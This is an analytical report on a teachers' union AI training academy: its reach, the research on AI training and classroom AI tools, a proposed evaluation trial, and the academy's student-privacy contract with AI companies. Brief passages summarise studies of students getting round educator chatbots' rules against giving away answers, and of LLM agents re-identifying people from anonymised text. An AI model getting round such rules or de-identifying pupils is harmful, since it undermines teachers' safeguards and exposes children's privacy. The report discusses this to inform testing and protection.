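Every agent Sparks described was for adults to use. This matters more now that New York City, the academy's home, has banned pupils in elementary, middle and most high schools from using AI for a year, because most teachers there can currently apply their training only to their own work. Sparks (2026) reported in September, in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, that Michael Mulgrew supports the ban and wants teachers who already have AI training to review classroom materials before the city considers lifting it.

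The UFT dates its courses from September 2025, and the San Antonio workshop took place the same year. The session in the March article was therefore not the academy's first overall, although a photo caption with the article describes it that way.

The San Antonio workshop was more basic. Teachers from the Northside district, which employs about 7,000, used chatbots and school AI tools to generate lesson plans and other materials. Torregrossa began with a pep talk for doubters, telling them that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". The Independent reports that Gabriela Aguirre, who teaches first grade in two languages, planned to make illustrated vocabulary cards in English and Spanish. It also reports that Celeste Simone could now translate a difficult passage into Spanish or Pashto in seconds, rewrite it for a lower reading level, and make picture books with her students' names as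 characters.

Even a beginners' workshop needs to cover privacy, because a teacher who types a child's first name, reading level and home language into a chatbot to make a picture book is giving it a description of a real child. The workshops cover privacy and safety, according to The Independent, but its article doesn't include any advice the trainers gave about names.

### How many teachers have taken part

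The published record consists mainly of single events:

| Date | Training | Number who took part |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | three days at UFT headquarters, with six hours on AI | "hundreds", including about 200 at the session Singer watched |
| By October 2025 | three-hour workshop in San Antonio | about 50 |
| September 2025 to about May 2026 | more than 20 UFT courses | no figure |
| 18 March 2026 | session on agents in New York | about 50 |
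| May 2026 | workshop attended by Education Week | no figure |
| 12 November to 15 December 2026 | four one-hour webinars, two of them still to come | no figure |

The three events with a usable number add up to about 300 people, less than 0.1% of the target. The true total must be higher, because the UFT has run many other courses. But Buyinza's June 2026 article for the AFT gives only the target, and neither the UFT's page nor Sparks's September report gives the number of people trained. None of the three lists the cities reached. Reporters describe sessions in New York and San Antonio, and the AFT says state affiliates host others.

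Some of the published figures are poor guides to attendance. "More than 20" trainings could mean 20 different courses or 20 sessions, attended by a few hundred teachers or several thousand. The academy's community on Share My Lesson shows only five members, but people register for the webinars separately, so membership isn't a good measure of how many watch them.

Any total for teachers trained would need a definition of "trained". According to the AFT's June 2026 article, the academy aims to "train" 400,000 teachers, which is firmer than the "support" promised at the launch, but the article gives no minimum number of hours. A total could include everyone who watched a recorded webinar or only those who earned a badge, and it could count a teacher who attended four webinars as one person or as four. Useful figures would count people separately from attendances and give the number who completed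 each kind of training.

#### The pace the target needs

Spread evenly over five years, 400,000 teachers means 80,000 a year, or about 6,700 a month. Seventeen months after the launch, the academy would have needed to train about 113,000 to be on schedule. If the deadline is July 2030, five years after the launch, it has 43 months left, and the pace it now needs depends on the missing total:

| Teachers trained so far | Pace needed until July 2030 |
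|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 111,000 a year |
| 10,000 | about 109,000 a year |
| 50,000 | about 98,000 a year |
| 113,000 | about 80,000 a year |

These totals are illustrations, not estimates. Some allowance for a slow start is reasonable because the academy had to write courses and prepare a building before it could teach at full speed. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the academy would have about six more months, and the pace needed from the lowest starting point would fall to about 98,000 teachers a year.

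Workshops alone can't come close to these numbers. Training 109,000 teachers a year would take about 42 workshops of 50 teachers every week of the year. Having coaches pass on the training would help more, but reaching 50 teachers in each of the 200 New York schools would add only 10,000, or 2.5% of the target.

Most of the 400,000 would therefore have to learn online. If the academy ran 40 live webinars a year, each would need more than 2,700 first-time attendees. Recordings and self-paced courses could reach teachers faster, and the target does not exclude them, but they also require the least from each teacher.

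### Other training programmes for teachers

School districts probably train far more teachers than the academy does. RAND predicted that nearly three-quarters of districts would have offered AI training by the autumn of 2025, according to Banerji. In the EdWeek surveys, the share of teachers with any AI training rose from 50% in the autumn of 2025 to 58% the following winter. The country has about four million teachers, so that rise would be about 320,000 people in a few months, slightly below the academy's five-year target. Part of the rise may be sampling error, and the academy may have trained some of these teachers.

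National programmes outside the districts tend to offer either many places or many hours:

| Programme | Length | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AFT and UFT academy | one to six hours, where published | target of 400,000 by 2030 |
| NEA microcredentials, funded by Microsoft | short online courses | target of 10,000 in the 2025–26 school year |
| NEA blended course, 2025 | six weeks, with credit for 15 hours | no figure |
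| aiEDU Trailblazer Fellowship, spring 2026 | 12 weeks | 150 |
| Scale AI's *Fundamentals of AI for Educators* | 12 hours | wider goal of 1,000 by 2029 |

The NEA's six-week course ran in May and June 2025. Teachers worked online to suggested deadlines and met by video on three evenings for 90 minutes each. The course was free for NEA members and cost others $100. It was longer than any academy session with a published length and was offered two months before the academy existed.

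aiEDU (2026), Alex Kotran's organisation, chose its 150 fellows from more than 600 applicants. They came from 140 schools in 35 states. That is a wide spread for such a small group, but it means roughly one teacher per school, and the effect on colleagues depends on what each fellow passes on. The number of applicants also suggests that the shortage in longer courses is of places. Many teachers in the EdWeek survey had little interest in learning more about AI, but enough were keen to fill this fellowship more than three times over.

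Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software to AI developers, launched its course on 30 October 2026 with the University of Missouri–St. Louis and a local school district. The course is free nationwide and self-paced. The company aims to reach 1,000 teachers, a goal that comes from a commitment it made to the White House, while the academy aims to reach 400,000.

AI companies also run training tied more closely to their products. Anthropic has a course on AI for teachers, developed with Teach For America, a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in low-income areas. In Detroit, it planned to train teachers at a few schools to use Claude for Teachers, its product for educators, and to study how their teaching changed. Google has its own AI training for teachers and is not a partner in the AFT's programme, according to KEYT's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers*. Google also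 has a deal with Utah's state education board to bring Gemini to every K–12 school there, which lets it reach teachers without a union.

States also offer training. EduTech's *AI Innovators in Education* describes North Dakota's workshops, which are open to teachers, librarians, counsellors and administrators. Participants practise writing prompts, investigate tools that suit their work and draft a guide to AI resources. The content resembles that of the academy's early workshops.

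The academy's target is much larger than those of the other national programmes in the table, but it doesn't reflect how long each teacher spends in training. If all 400,000 teachers watched a one-hour webinar, they would receive 400,000 hours of training in total. The NEA's 15-hour course would provide more than that with 27,000 teachers.

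## Whether training teachers in AI improves teaching

No one appears to have published an evaluation of the academy or announced a plan for one, so the best guide to its training is research on other courses and on AI tools. The training helps pupils only if teachers learn from it and use what they learn at work, their lessons improve or take less time to prepare, and pupils learn more as a result. Researchers know a fair amount about teachers' confidence after an AI course, something about the time AI saves them, and very little about whether pupils benefit when their teachers take a course.

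In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of research on generative AI in education. They found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, and 12 of those tested tools that educators use. None of the 12 tested a course in using AI. The closest is an English trial that gave teachers ChatGPT and a written guide.

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, is preparing a randomised trial of AI training for teachers. AIR's *Teaching with AI* invites school districts to join the trial and take free training modules during the 2026–27 school year. A lottery will decide who gets the training, which matters because teachers who volunteer for an AI course probably differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their teaching. AIR plans to measure results for both teachers and pupils. A good result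 would show that AI training can work, but it would not show that the academy's training works, because the modules are not the academy's.

### What teachers learn from short courses

Short online courses do seem to make teachers more comfortable with AI. Bagiati, Urrea and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying AI*, randomly assigned teachers in seven countries to one of five free courses, each lasting roughly two to six hours. That is close to the length of the academy's own sessions, and one of the five courses came from Microsoft. The American teachers' answers changed a good deal:

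| American teachers who felt | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| familiar with generative AI | 34% | 76% |
| comfortable writing prompts | 61% | 84% |
| able to create teaching resources with it | 57% | 84% |
| comfortable explaining machine learning | 10% | 21% |

These figures record how teachers felt, which did not reliably match what they knew. Many teachers in Ghana said they understood AI bias better after their course, but their answers to test questions on bias had not measurably improved. American teachers mostly answered the questions on machine learning correctly, although 79% were still uncomfortable explaining it.

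The lottery is also of limited help here because the control group took another AI course, called Day of AI. The study can compare the courses with one another, but not with no training. Some teachers would have learned about AI that summer anyway.

Many teachers also dropped out. Depending on the course, 40% to 58% of those who started reported finishing, and the "after" column leaves out anyone who didn't return the second survey. Day of AI had the lowest completion rate but the highest share of finishers who reported growth in their own learning (53%), perhaps only because the less interested teachers had already left.

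*Fostering AI literacy in education*, a study of 60 secondary school teachers, has a more useful comparison because it includes a control group. The trained teachers improved in general knowledge of AI, familiarity with its techniques and ability to tell AI from other technology. This is firmer evidence that a course can teach teachers about AI, though the sample is small.

Reviews of the wider research reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence in Teacher Professional Development* covers 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025. In most of them, AI was the subject of the training. Teachers mostly gained knowledge and motivation, and some reportedly changed how they taught. But few studies had control groups, most were small and short, and only one reported results for pupils, which were slightly positive. *Empowering teachers with artificial intelligence literacy*, a review of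 19 studies from 2015 to 2024, also found generally positive effects.

England's National Institute of Teaching is more cautious. Its *Artificial intelligence enabled professional learning* rates the evidence as weak and notes that most reported gains in confidence come from teachers' own accounts. Well over three-quarters of the studies it covers have no pupil results. The paper bears less directly on the academy, however, because it is mainly about using AI to train teachers, for example through simulated classrooms, and much of the research predates ChatGPT.

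### What they do with it afterwards

The two studies of individual courses above measured knowledge and confidence but not practice. The third recent study, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recorded what people did with AI, but its 87 participants worked in higher education, not schools.

They took a self-paced online course designed to last nine weeks at about four hours a week, much longer than any academy session with a published length. By the end of the second of its four modules, each had built at least one chatbot for their own work. They used Playlab, a non-profit platform that stores each chatbot's instructions and conversations, so the researchers could examine 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages.

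Some of the training carried over into work. Educators didn't have to release their chatbots, but 36 of the 214 reached students or staff, and other course participants tried 63. About three-quarters of the chatbots' replies to real users followed the educator's instructions.

The educators' habits were weaker. They filled in the parts of the course's template, such as the chatbot's role and audience, and often left its stock wording alone. They seldom used techniques outside the template. Only 31% of the chatbots had a worked example in their instructions, and 2% had an instruction to reason step by step. Educators mentioned confidentiality in the instructions they wrote themselves for three of 187 chatbots (1.6%).

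Testing was the biggest gap. Educators repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of the chatbots. They mostly tried questions a cooperative student would ask, but some students wanted finished answers or ghostwritten essays. Xiao and colleagues counted 23 cases in which users tried a particular kind of misuse on a particular chatbot, and the educators had tested for only six. When chatbots wrongly gave away answers, 92% of the failures came from ones whose instructions already forbade it, but the educators had not tested whether students could get around the rule.

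This suggests that the academy, which has taught teachers to build AI agents, should have them attack their own tools before pupils do. The study doesn't show that training caused any of the behaviour, because it had no control group and no measurements from before the course. It also left out anyone who enrolled but didn't build a chatbot. More testing was not linked to fewer failures, but 36 released chatbots are too few to settle whether testing helps.

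Schoolteachers may also learn a tool and then find no use for it. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) paid 21 teachers in Washington state by the hour to try a system in which teachers write the instructions for pupils' conversations with AI. Sixteen used it in class, with 878 pupils. Two never finished setting it up, and three decided it didn't fit what they were teaching that term. Because these were paid volunteers, the share who used it in class would probably be lower among ordinary teachers.

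Pupils may not respond differently even when teachers change how they teach. Walker and colleagues describe a five-month trial in which 369 American mathematics and science teachers received automated feedback on their lessons, encouraging them to ask more questions that probe pupils' thinking. The teachers asked 20% more of these questions, but the researchers detected no change in how much pupils talked or how they reasoned.

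### Time saved and the quality of lessons

A trial in England found a much smaller time saving than the 5.9 hours a week that weekly AI users in the Gallup survey had estimated for themselves.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them* describes a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. The foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching, asked the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) to evaluate the results. Half of the schools, with 129 of the teachers, were randomly chosen to receive ChatGPT and a guide. For ten weeks, these teachers used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while the others agreed not to use generative AI for those lessons.

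NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for those without it, a saving of 25.3 minutes or 31%. These figures cover weeks six to ten, after teachers had had some practice. A panel that judged lesson materials without knowing who had used ChatGPT detected no loss of quality.

Gallup's figure is about 14 times as large, but it covers AI use at work in general, while the trial measured only preparation for one subject in two year groups. If AI cuts the time for a task by 31%, a teacher would need roughly 19 hours of such tasks a week to save 5.9 hours (5.9 ÷ 0.31). Some teachers may well have that much planning, marking and paperwork that AI can speed up, but 19 hours seems high for an average.

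The English result dates from 2024, and AI systems can now do much more of the work, so savings today could be larger. The trial also couldn't isolate the effect of the guide, because it had no third group using ChatGPT without it. That comparison matters most to an organisation offering training.

The foundation then ran a trial of Aila, a free AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, an English public body that publishes teaching materials. Storer reported in *Schools wanted for AI lesson planning trial* that the foundation was looking for about 450 teachers in 86 primary schools. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, one group of teachers used Aila for ten weeks in autumn 2025 while the other avoided it, and both recorded their time in weekly diaries. This time both groups could use other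 AI tools. The trial therefore tests what one planner adds to whatever teachers already use, so its result isn't comparable with the 31%. But its conditions are closer to those in American schools, where most teachers had already tried AI by 2025.

#### When teachers have AI and pupils lose interest

The American education non-profit Bellwether (2025) complains that schools mostly judge AI tools by hours saved or logins rather than by whether teaching improves. A trial in Turkey shows why this is a problem. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of private schools an AI assistant, while the rest carried on as usual. The trial covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades 5 to 12. Teachers mainly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

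Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results didn't change, but pupils of the weaker teachers scored lower and became less confident.

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the AI's work as a first draft, while weaker ones used it unchanged (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The researchers didn't watch lessons or analyse the materials, so this is a guess. Teachers in the control group were also free to use other AI tools, so the trial compared a purpose-built assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves, rather than with teaching without AI.

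The result can support the academy or count against it. If unedited AI materials caused the harm, teachers need to learn to edit them, and the academy asks them to do that in its mathematics webinars. But no one has tested whether such training would prevent the harm. Motivation fell more in the classes of teachers who had already been using AI heavily, so their experience with it did not protect their pupils.

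A narrower tool produced the opposite pattern among weaker staff. Walker and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a tutor might say next during an online mathematics session. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils. Pupils were between 4 and 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor had the tool, and those with less experienced or lower-rated tutors gained most. Tutor CoPilot gave expert advice on one step at a time, while the Turkish assistant could write a whole lesson for a teacher who might not notice its faults. This could plausibly explain the different results, but the trials differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

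### Whether pupils learn more

Research on ordinary teacher training gives some idea of what to expect from training in AI. The strongest results come from coaching, in which an expert observes teachers individually and works with them on their lessons over weeks or months. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) pooled 60 studies and found that, on average, coaching improved the quality of teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and pupils' achievement by 0.18. Larger programmes had weaker results, and in those with 100 or more teachers the gain in achievement was only about 0.1.

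Long training courses for teachers can fail to raise pupils' scores. *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge* (2016), by Garet and colleagues, reported a randomised trial that gave fourth-grade teachers 93 hours of training in mathematics. The teachers learned more mathematics and improved some parts of their teaching, but their pupils' scores did not rise. One of the academy's much shorter sessions is unlikely to raise test scores on its own.

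The Turkish trial gave teachers an AI tool for a term, and average exam results did not change. This weakens a reasonable argument that supporters could make for AI training. Most courses ask teachers to change their habits, which is hard, while an AI course introduces them to a tool they may go on using every day.

#### Pupils who use AI themselves

The best-known trials concern AI tools that pupils use, and people on both sides of the dispute over AI in schools cite them. They matter to the academy because its teachers may have to decide whether and how a class uses AI. These five trials come from the review by Walker and colleagues:

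| Pupils | What they used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in Turkish high schools | GPT-4 for mathematics practice, in a plain version and one with safeguards | plain version: 17% worse in an exam without AI; safeguards reduced the harm |
| 1,423 in grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks | 0.258 standard deviations better in mathematics |
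| 6,997 in grades 6–8 in the United States | an AI tutor inside a mathematics practice program | slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
| 770 in Taiwanese high schools | an AI tutor for programming, with problems in a personalised or a fixed order | 0.15 standard deviations better with the personalised order |
| 344 aged 14–15 in England | a chatbot, note-taking or both, to study two texts | worst understanding and recall with the chatbot alone |

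*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the Turkish high-school trial. Pupils did better during practice with the plain chatbot but worse once they had to work alone, so a teacher looking only at the practice marks would have thought the chatbot was helping. The safer version withheld the answers and gave hints that drew on guidance from teachers.

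The Sierra Leone result is the largest gain in the table, equivalent to moving from the middle of a class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google helped run this trial of its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful. Teachers also had a large role in the lessons. They set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. The trial shows that a lesson built around AI can work better than an ordinary lesson, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of how teachers used it.

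The American trial is the largest, and its setting is the most like the classrooms of the academy's teachers. Its AI tutor gave hints and explanations, as a well-designed tutor should, but produced no overall benefit. When pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor helped them with one of the practised questions but not on the broader test.

Outside trials, some students seem to use chatbots to avoid practice. Walker and colleagues cite an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics program that Americans use from grade 5 to college. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on text problems they could paste into a chatbot than on graph problems they could not. On later supervised questions, the odds of answering the text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The researchers could not see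 who had used a chatbot, and other changes over those years may explain part of the fall.

This makes it hard to decide what a course should teach. The Turkish trial suggests that teachers should choose tools that withhold answers. But in another trial, 199 American college students did better on a test when a chatbot had immediately given them the answer and an explanation than when it had started with encouragement and hints. The students' ages and the type of task may explain the difference. Trainers can safely tell teachers not to let AI do the work that pupils need to practise, and warn them that pupils can enjoy a tool without learning more from it. More detailed rules about hints and timing would go beyond the evidence.

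The best evidence for putting teachers in charge comes from universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. Instructors designed an AI tool to suit their own students, with technical support and a platform for sharing ideas. The researchers found that learning improved, as measured by exams that students took without AI. The academy likewise wants teachers to shape how their classes use AI. But the instructors in the trial taught adults and had continuing technical help, which is much more support than a workshop provides.

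### A trial that could test the academy

The academy could test its training with a randomised trial of schools. Randomising individual teachers would work less well, because colleagues share lesson plans and the academy wants its coaches to pass the training on. Schools that want the training would enter a lottery, with half receiving it immediately and the rest a year later. Teachers in the waiting schools could still attend their district's AI courses, so the trial would measure what the academy adds to the training already available.

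The training should be a full course of stated length. The researchers would count every eligible teacher in the chosen schools, including those who skipped sessions, because comparing only the keen ones would undo the lottery. An evaluator with no money from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic should publish the plan in advance and measure several things:

- what teachers know, through a test with right and wrong answers at the end of the course and again six months later
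- how they teach, through lesson observations and lesson materials that judges mark without knowing which group they came from
- how they handle privacy, by checking a sample of their prompts for details that could identify a pupil
- how long they work, through diaries that include the time they spend checking what AI has produced
- how pupils fare, through state tests and a survey of motivation
- which AI products the teachers use a year later, since critics say that the funders are buying future customers

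The trial has to be large enough to detect a gain in pupils' results. A gain of 0.10 standard deviations is a sensible target because large coaching programmes have achieved roughly that. The calculation below uses the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. It assumes four teachers per school and 25 pupils per teacher.

1. If every pupil were independent of the others, each group would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² = 1,568 pupils.
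2. Pupils at the same school tend to get similar results, so each extra one adds less information. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools, the number has to rise by a factor of 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.15 = 15.85, to about 24,850.
3. Earlier test scores predict later ones. If they explain 75% of the variation, both between schools and within them, the trial needs only a quarter as many pupils, or about 6,210.
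4. At 100 pupils a school, that makes 63 schools in each group and 126 altogether. If 15% of schools drop out, the academy should recruit about 150.

The trial would then start with 150 schools, 600 teachers and 15,000 pupils. The 15% and 75% in steps 2 and 3 are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them and on the size of the effect:

| Assumption changed | Schools needed, before dropouts |
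|---|---|
| none | 126 |
| 20% of the variation lies between schools | 164 |
| only 16 in 21 teachers use the training, as in the Washington pilot, and the others' pupils gain nothing | 216 |
| earlier scores explain 50% of the variation | 250 |
| the true gain is 0.05 standard deviations | 498 |

A trial of teachers alone could be much smaller. If the training improved teaching as much as coaching does on average, 48 schools with four teachers each would be enough to detect the improvement, under the same assumption about how similar teachers within a school are. This trial would not measure whether children learned more, but it would show whether the training changes lessons. If it didn't, the academy would have little reason to pay for the larger trial.

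Finding enough schools for a trial should be possible. The more than 200 New York schools where coaching was planned could have been enough, and choosing by lottery which went first would have created a comparison group at little extra cost. In most grades, a trial there now could test only teachers' own use of AI, because the city has banned pupils in those grades from using it for one year.

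## What the academy's privacy and safety standard requires of AI companies

The National Academy for AI Instruction issued the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard) in September 2026. The Standard is a contract with ten principles, all binding on any company that signs it. Training can teach teachers not to type pupils' names into a chatbot, but it can't control what the chatbot's maker does with the text, so the academy tries to do that through the contract. Microsoft signed on 7 September, and Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). A district that wants to enforce the terms itself has to add them to its own agreement with the company.

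### How the contract sorts data

The protection a piece of data gets depends mostly on which of these definitions it meets:

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Student Data | information directly related to an identifiable student | a name, a grade, a prompt, a device identifier, a voice recording |
| Covered Data | Student Data, plus data that teachers, administrators or the district own or generate when using the company's educational products | a lesson plan |
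| Memory Files | anything a product saves about a user between sessions; always Covered Data | a note that a pupil prefers short explanations |
| Telemetry Data | de-identified technical data on how a product runs; never Covered Data | the number of uploads that failed in a district last week |

The definition of Student Data is deliberately broad, and anyone unsure whether something counts must treat it as Student Data. The definition of Covered Data benefits teachers because it includes lesson plans that mention no pupil.

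Most of the Standard's limits apply only to Covered Data, so they don't restrict telemetry. To count as telemetry, data must be de-identified so that nobody could reasonably link it to a particular student or educator. A company may still link it to a district, but only for security, reliability, debugging, capacity planning, service health, overall performance monitoring and "product improvements". The company may not use telemetry to train generative models, profile users, personalise a pupil's results, infer behaviour, or advertise.

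### No training on school data

Under Principle 1, a company may not use Covered Data to train, fine-tune, update, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The ban on benchmarking, or measuring how well a model performs, means a company can't test a new chatbot on real pupils' questions, even if it doesn't train the chatbot on them.

The ban also applies to de-identified and aggregated data. A company may use artificial data only if no Covered Data went into making it, so it may not have a model write essays based on pupils' real ones and then train on the artificial versions.

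The ban applies to data the company collected before it signed, and it continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. It also binds the company's contractors. It doesn't apply to another company's model that a district has set up for itself.

#### The safety exception

A company may use Covered Data to protect users from harm or to keep the product secure. The harms listed include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence and bullying. Several conditions apply:

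- The company may use only the minimum data reasonably necessary, and only for that safety or security purpose.
- It may keep the data only as long as that purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify it.
- It must have records that let an auditor check what it did and why.
- If anyone questions the use, the company has to show that it met the conditions.

The exception allows a company to use pupils' data to improve a safety classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, but not to improve a general-purpose model.

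That rule is easy to apply when the classifier is a separate program, but the contract also lets companies build safety functions into a larger model. If one model both tutors pupils and spots signs of self-harm, training it to spot those signs better also changes the model that tutors them. The wording appears to allow this as long as the aim is safety, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the training had also improved the tutoring.

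Each year, a senior officer of the company must sign a statement that the company trained on no Covered Data outside the exception, and that nothing learned in its safety systems passed into another model or product. The contract calls this statement "required", but the company has to provide it only on request, so the academy needs to ask every year.

### What companies may collect and keep

Principle 2 limits collection to what a product strictly needs in order to work. This can include a pupil's class, teacher or approximate location. Without the district's written approval, a company may not:

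- track precise location
- track behaviour, log keystrokes or continuously monitor attention
- build long-term profiles of pupils or teachers
- collect biometric data, including face recognition, voice prints, eye tracking and inferences about emotion

The AFT announced that under the agreement "students can never be tracked", but the contract allows tracking if a district approves it in writing. The location rule has another exception for documented safety or operational needs.

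Microsoft has an exemption from the whole list for two products, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise public speaking. They have to process a student's voice to give feedback. The exemption describes them as using only the data needed for feedback, during an activity the user has started, and not using it for monitoring or profiling.

Before switching on a new feature likely to increase the risk to pupils, a company must carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what could go wrong with people's data. The company follows its own standard method for the assessment and shares the relevant documents in confidence on request.

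#### Ownership and deletion

Under Principle 3, Covered Data belongs to the district and its students. The company may never sell it or use it for advertising, research or product development. It may share the data only to provide the service, comply with the law or keep minors safe. It must store the data in North America or the European Union and let the district find out which region it uses.

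The district sets how long the company keeps data and can start a deletion itself. The company then has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems, unless it must keep the data by law or for a safety investigation. Six months is a long time to take to delete a child's work. On its *Claude for Teachers* help page, Anthropic commits to deleting a departing district's data within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. The two deadlines cover slightly different situations, but Anthropic's suggests that the academy could have asked for a shorter one.

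The rules on memory are stricter. If a product saves information about a pupil between sessions, the pupil must be able to see it in plain language, permanently erase it, and use the product with memory switched off. Parents of younger pupils can do the same through the school. Districts must switch off any memory feature not covered by their own deletion settings or equally protective controls.

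### What happens to a pupil's essay

Even when a district has adopted the Standard and licensed an AI tool, a teacher may still need the district's permission to upload pupils' work to it, for example to get comments on the structure of an eighth grader's essay about a family holiday. Sparks reports that Anthropic warned in August 2026 that uploading pupils' work without further approval from the district could violate FERPA, because the work might identify a pupil.

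When a teacher asks an AI to comment on a pupil's essay, the essay, the request and the AI's comments are all Covered Data. The AI company can't train its models on any of them, even after removing the pupil's name.

The district can have the company delete them at the end of each session or store them for longer, and the contract sets no clear maximum. Principle 10 mentions a maximum retention period "as described in Principle 3", but Principle 3 gives only the deadline for completing a deletion.

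If a district administrator starts the deletion on 1 March 2027, the company has until 28 August to remove the essay from its active systems. It must also delete backup copies within a cycle of at most 180 days, but the contract doesn't specify when that cycle starts. If the cycle starts only after the active copy is deleted, a backup could last until 24 February 2028. The Standard gives the teacher no separate right to have the essay deleted.

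The tool might also save a note for next time, for example that a pupil has trouble with paragraphs. The pupil has a right to see and erase the note. But it would probably be in the teacher's account, and the contract has no procedure for telling a pupil who has never used the tool that the note exists.

The company may record that someone in the district uploaded a file, such as an essay, and waited four seconds for a reply, and may use this telemetry to make the tool faster. Telemetry covers only technical and operational data, so it should not include the essay itself.

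A safety system may scan the essay for signs of danger. If the pupil writes about wanting to die, the company may keep the essay for as long as that safety purpose reasonably requires, even after the district deletes its copy. The company may also use the essay to improve the classifier that finds such passages, but not to improve the chatbot's comments on essays.

### Whether telemetry can identify a pupil

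Sparks describes how separate pieces of school information could identify a child even if none of them includes the child's name. One teacher uploads notes on reading support for pupils with a particular type of dyslexia. A pupil's essay about a family fight on a trip to Maine shows signs of the same condition. Another teacher asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a holiday in Maine. Together, these could reveal the child's identity, disability and trouble at home.

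All three documents would be Covered Data, so the company couldn't use them for training or product development, even with the names removed. The example would be a problem for the Standard only if a company treated such text as telemetry after removing the names.

AI has made that kind of text much easier to trace. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their profiles are easier to find than most.

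*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested the usual remedy, masking names. Wen and Li used an AI model to generate 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best AI agents named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li then masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that could be correctly identified, and at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of that sample. The people in the study were adults who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. Most schoolchildren have left far less online, so a stranger would probably identify fewer of them.

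Usage logs are closer to telemetry. At least two studies have tested re-identification with student data specifically, although Sparks wrote that none had. *De-identification is Insufficient to Protect Student Privacy* (2021) showed that researchers could discover sensitive information about students by linking de-identified data. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) analysed logs from several learning tools, including one semester of e-book use by 752 Japanese secondary pupils. The e-book logs recorded actions such as turning a page or highlighting a passage, and when each happened.

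Ito and colleagues picked a few events at random from one pupil's log, with times rounded to the minute, and checked whether any other pupil's log contained the same events. If not, those few events were enough to single out that pupil. They found a "substantial" risk of re-identification. To put a name to the log, however, someone would also need to know when a particular pupil was working, perhaps from social media posts or from sitting in the same classroom.

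The Standard's definition of telemetry partly addresses the risk of re-identification by excluding data that someone could reasonably link to a pupil. A company that treats such data as telemetry is breaking the contract, but the breach is hard to detect because the contract doesn't require companies to test whether their telemetry can be re-identified, or to retest old data as AI improves. The contract also doesn't explicitly ban trying to re-identify someone, although it bans building profiles of individual users.

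"Product improvements" is also vague, because the contract doesn't define it. The contract's ban on training with telemetry mentions only generative models, so a company could argue that it may train other kinds of model on telemetry, whether for a use that seems harmless, such as forecasting demand for its servers, or for a harmful one. The bans on selling data and keeping it longer than necessary don't cover telemetry, because they apply only to Covered Data. If each company had to publish a list of the data it collects as telemetry, districts could at least check for anything that might identify a pupil.

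### What the AI may do

Principle 4 covers how the products behave. The AFT's announcement said AI could not make decisions without human oversight. The contract is looser, because a system complies if it allows "meaningful human review or prior approval". A tool could grade an essay automatically as long as a teacher had a real chance to check the grade, even if the teacher never did.

The contract's plainest bans on particular uses of AI in schools don't bind the companies. They are part of what the academy promises to teach. Its courses must tell educators not to use AI for:

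- automated grading without human review
- automated disciplinary decisions or recommendations
- automated placement decisions, such as course selection, ability groups or special education referrals
- emotional or psychological assessment of pupils or educators
- surveillance to predict how pupils or educators will behave

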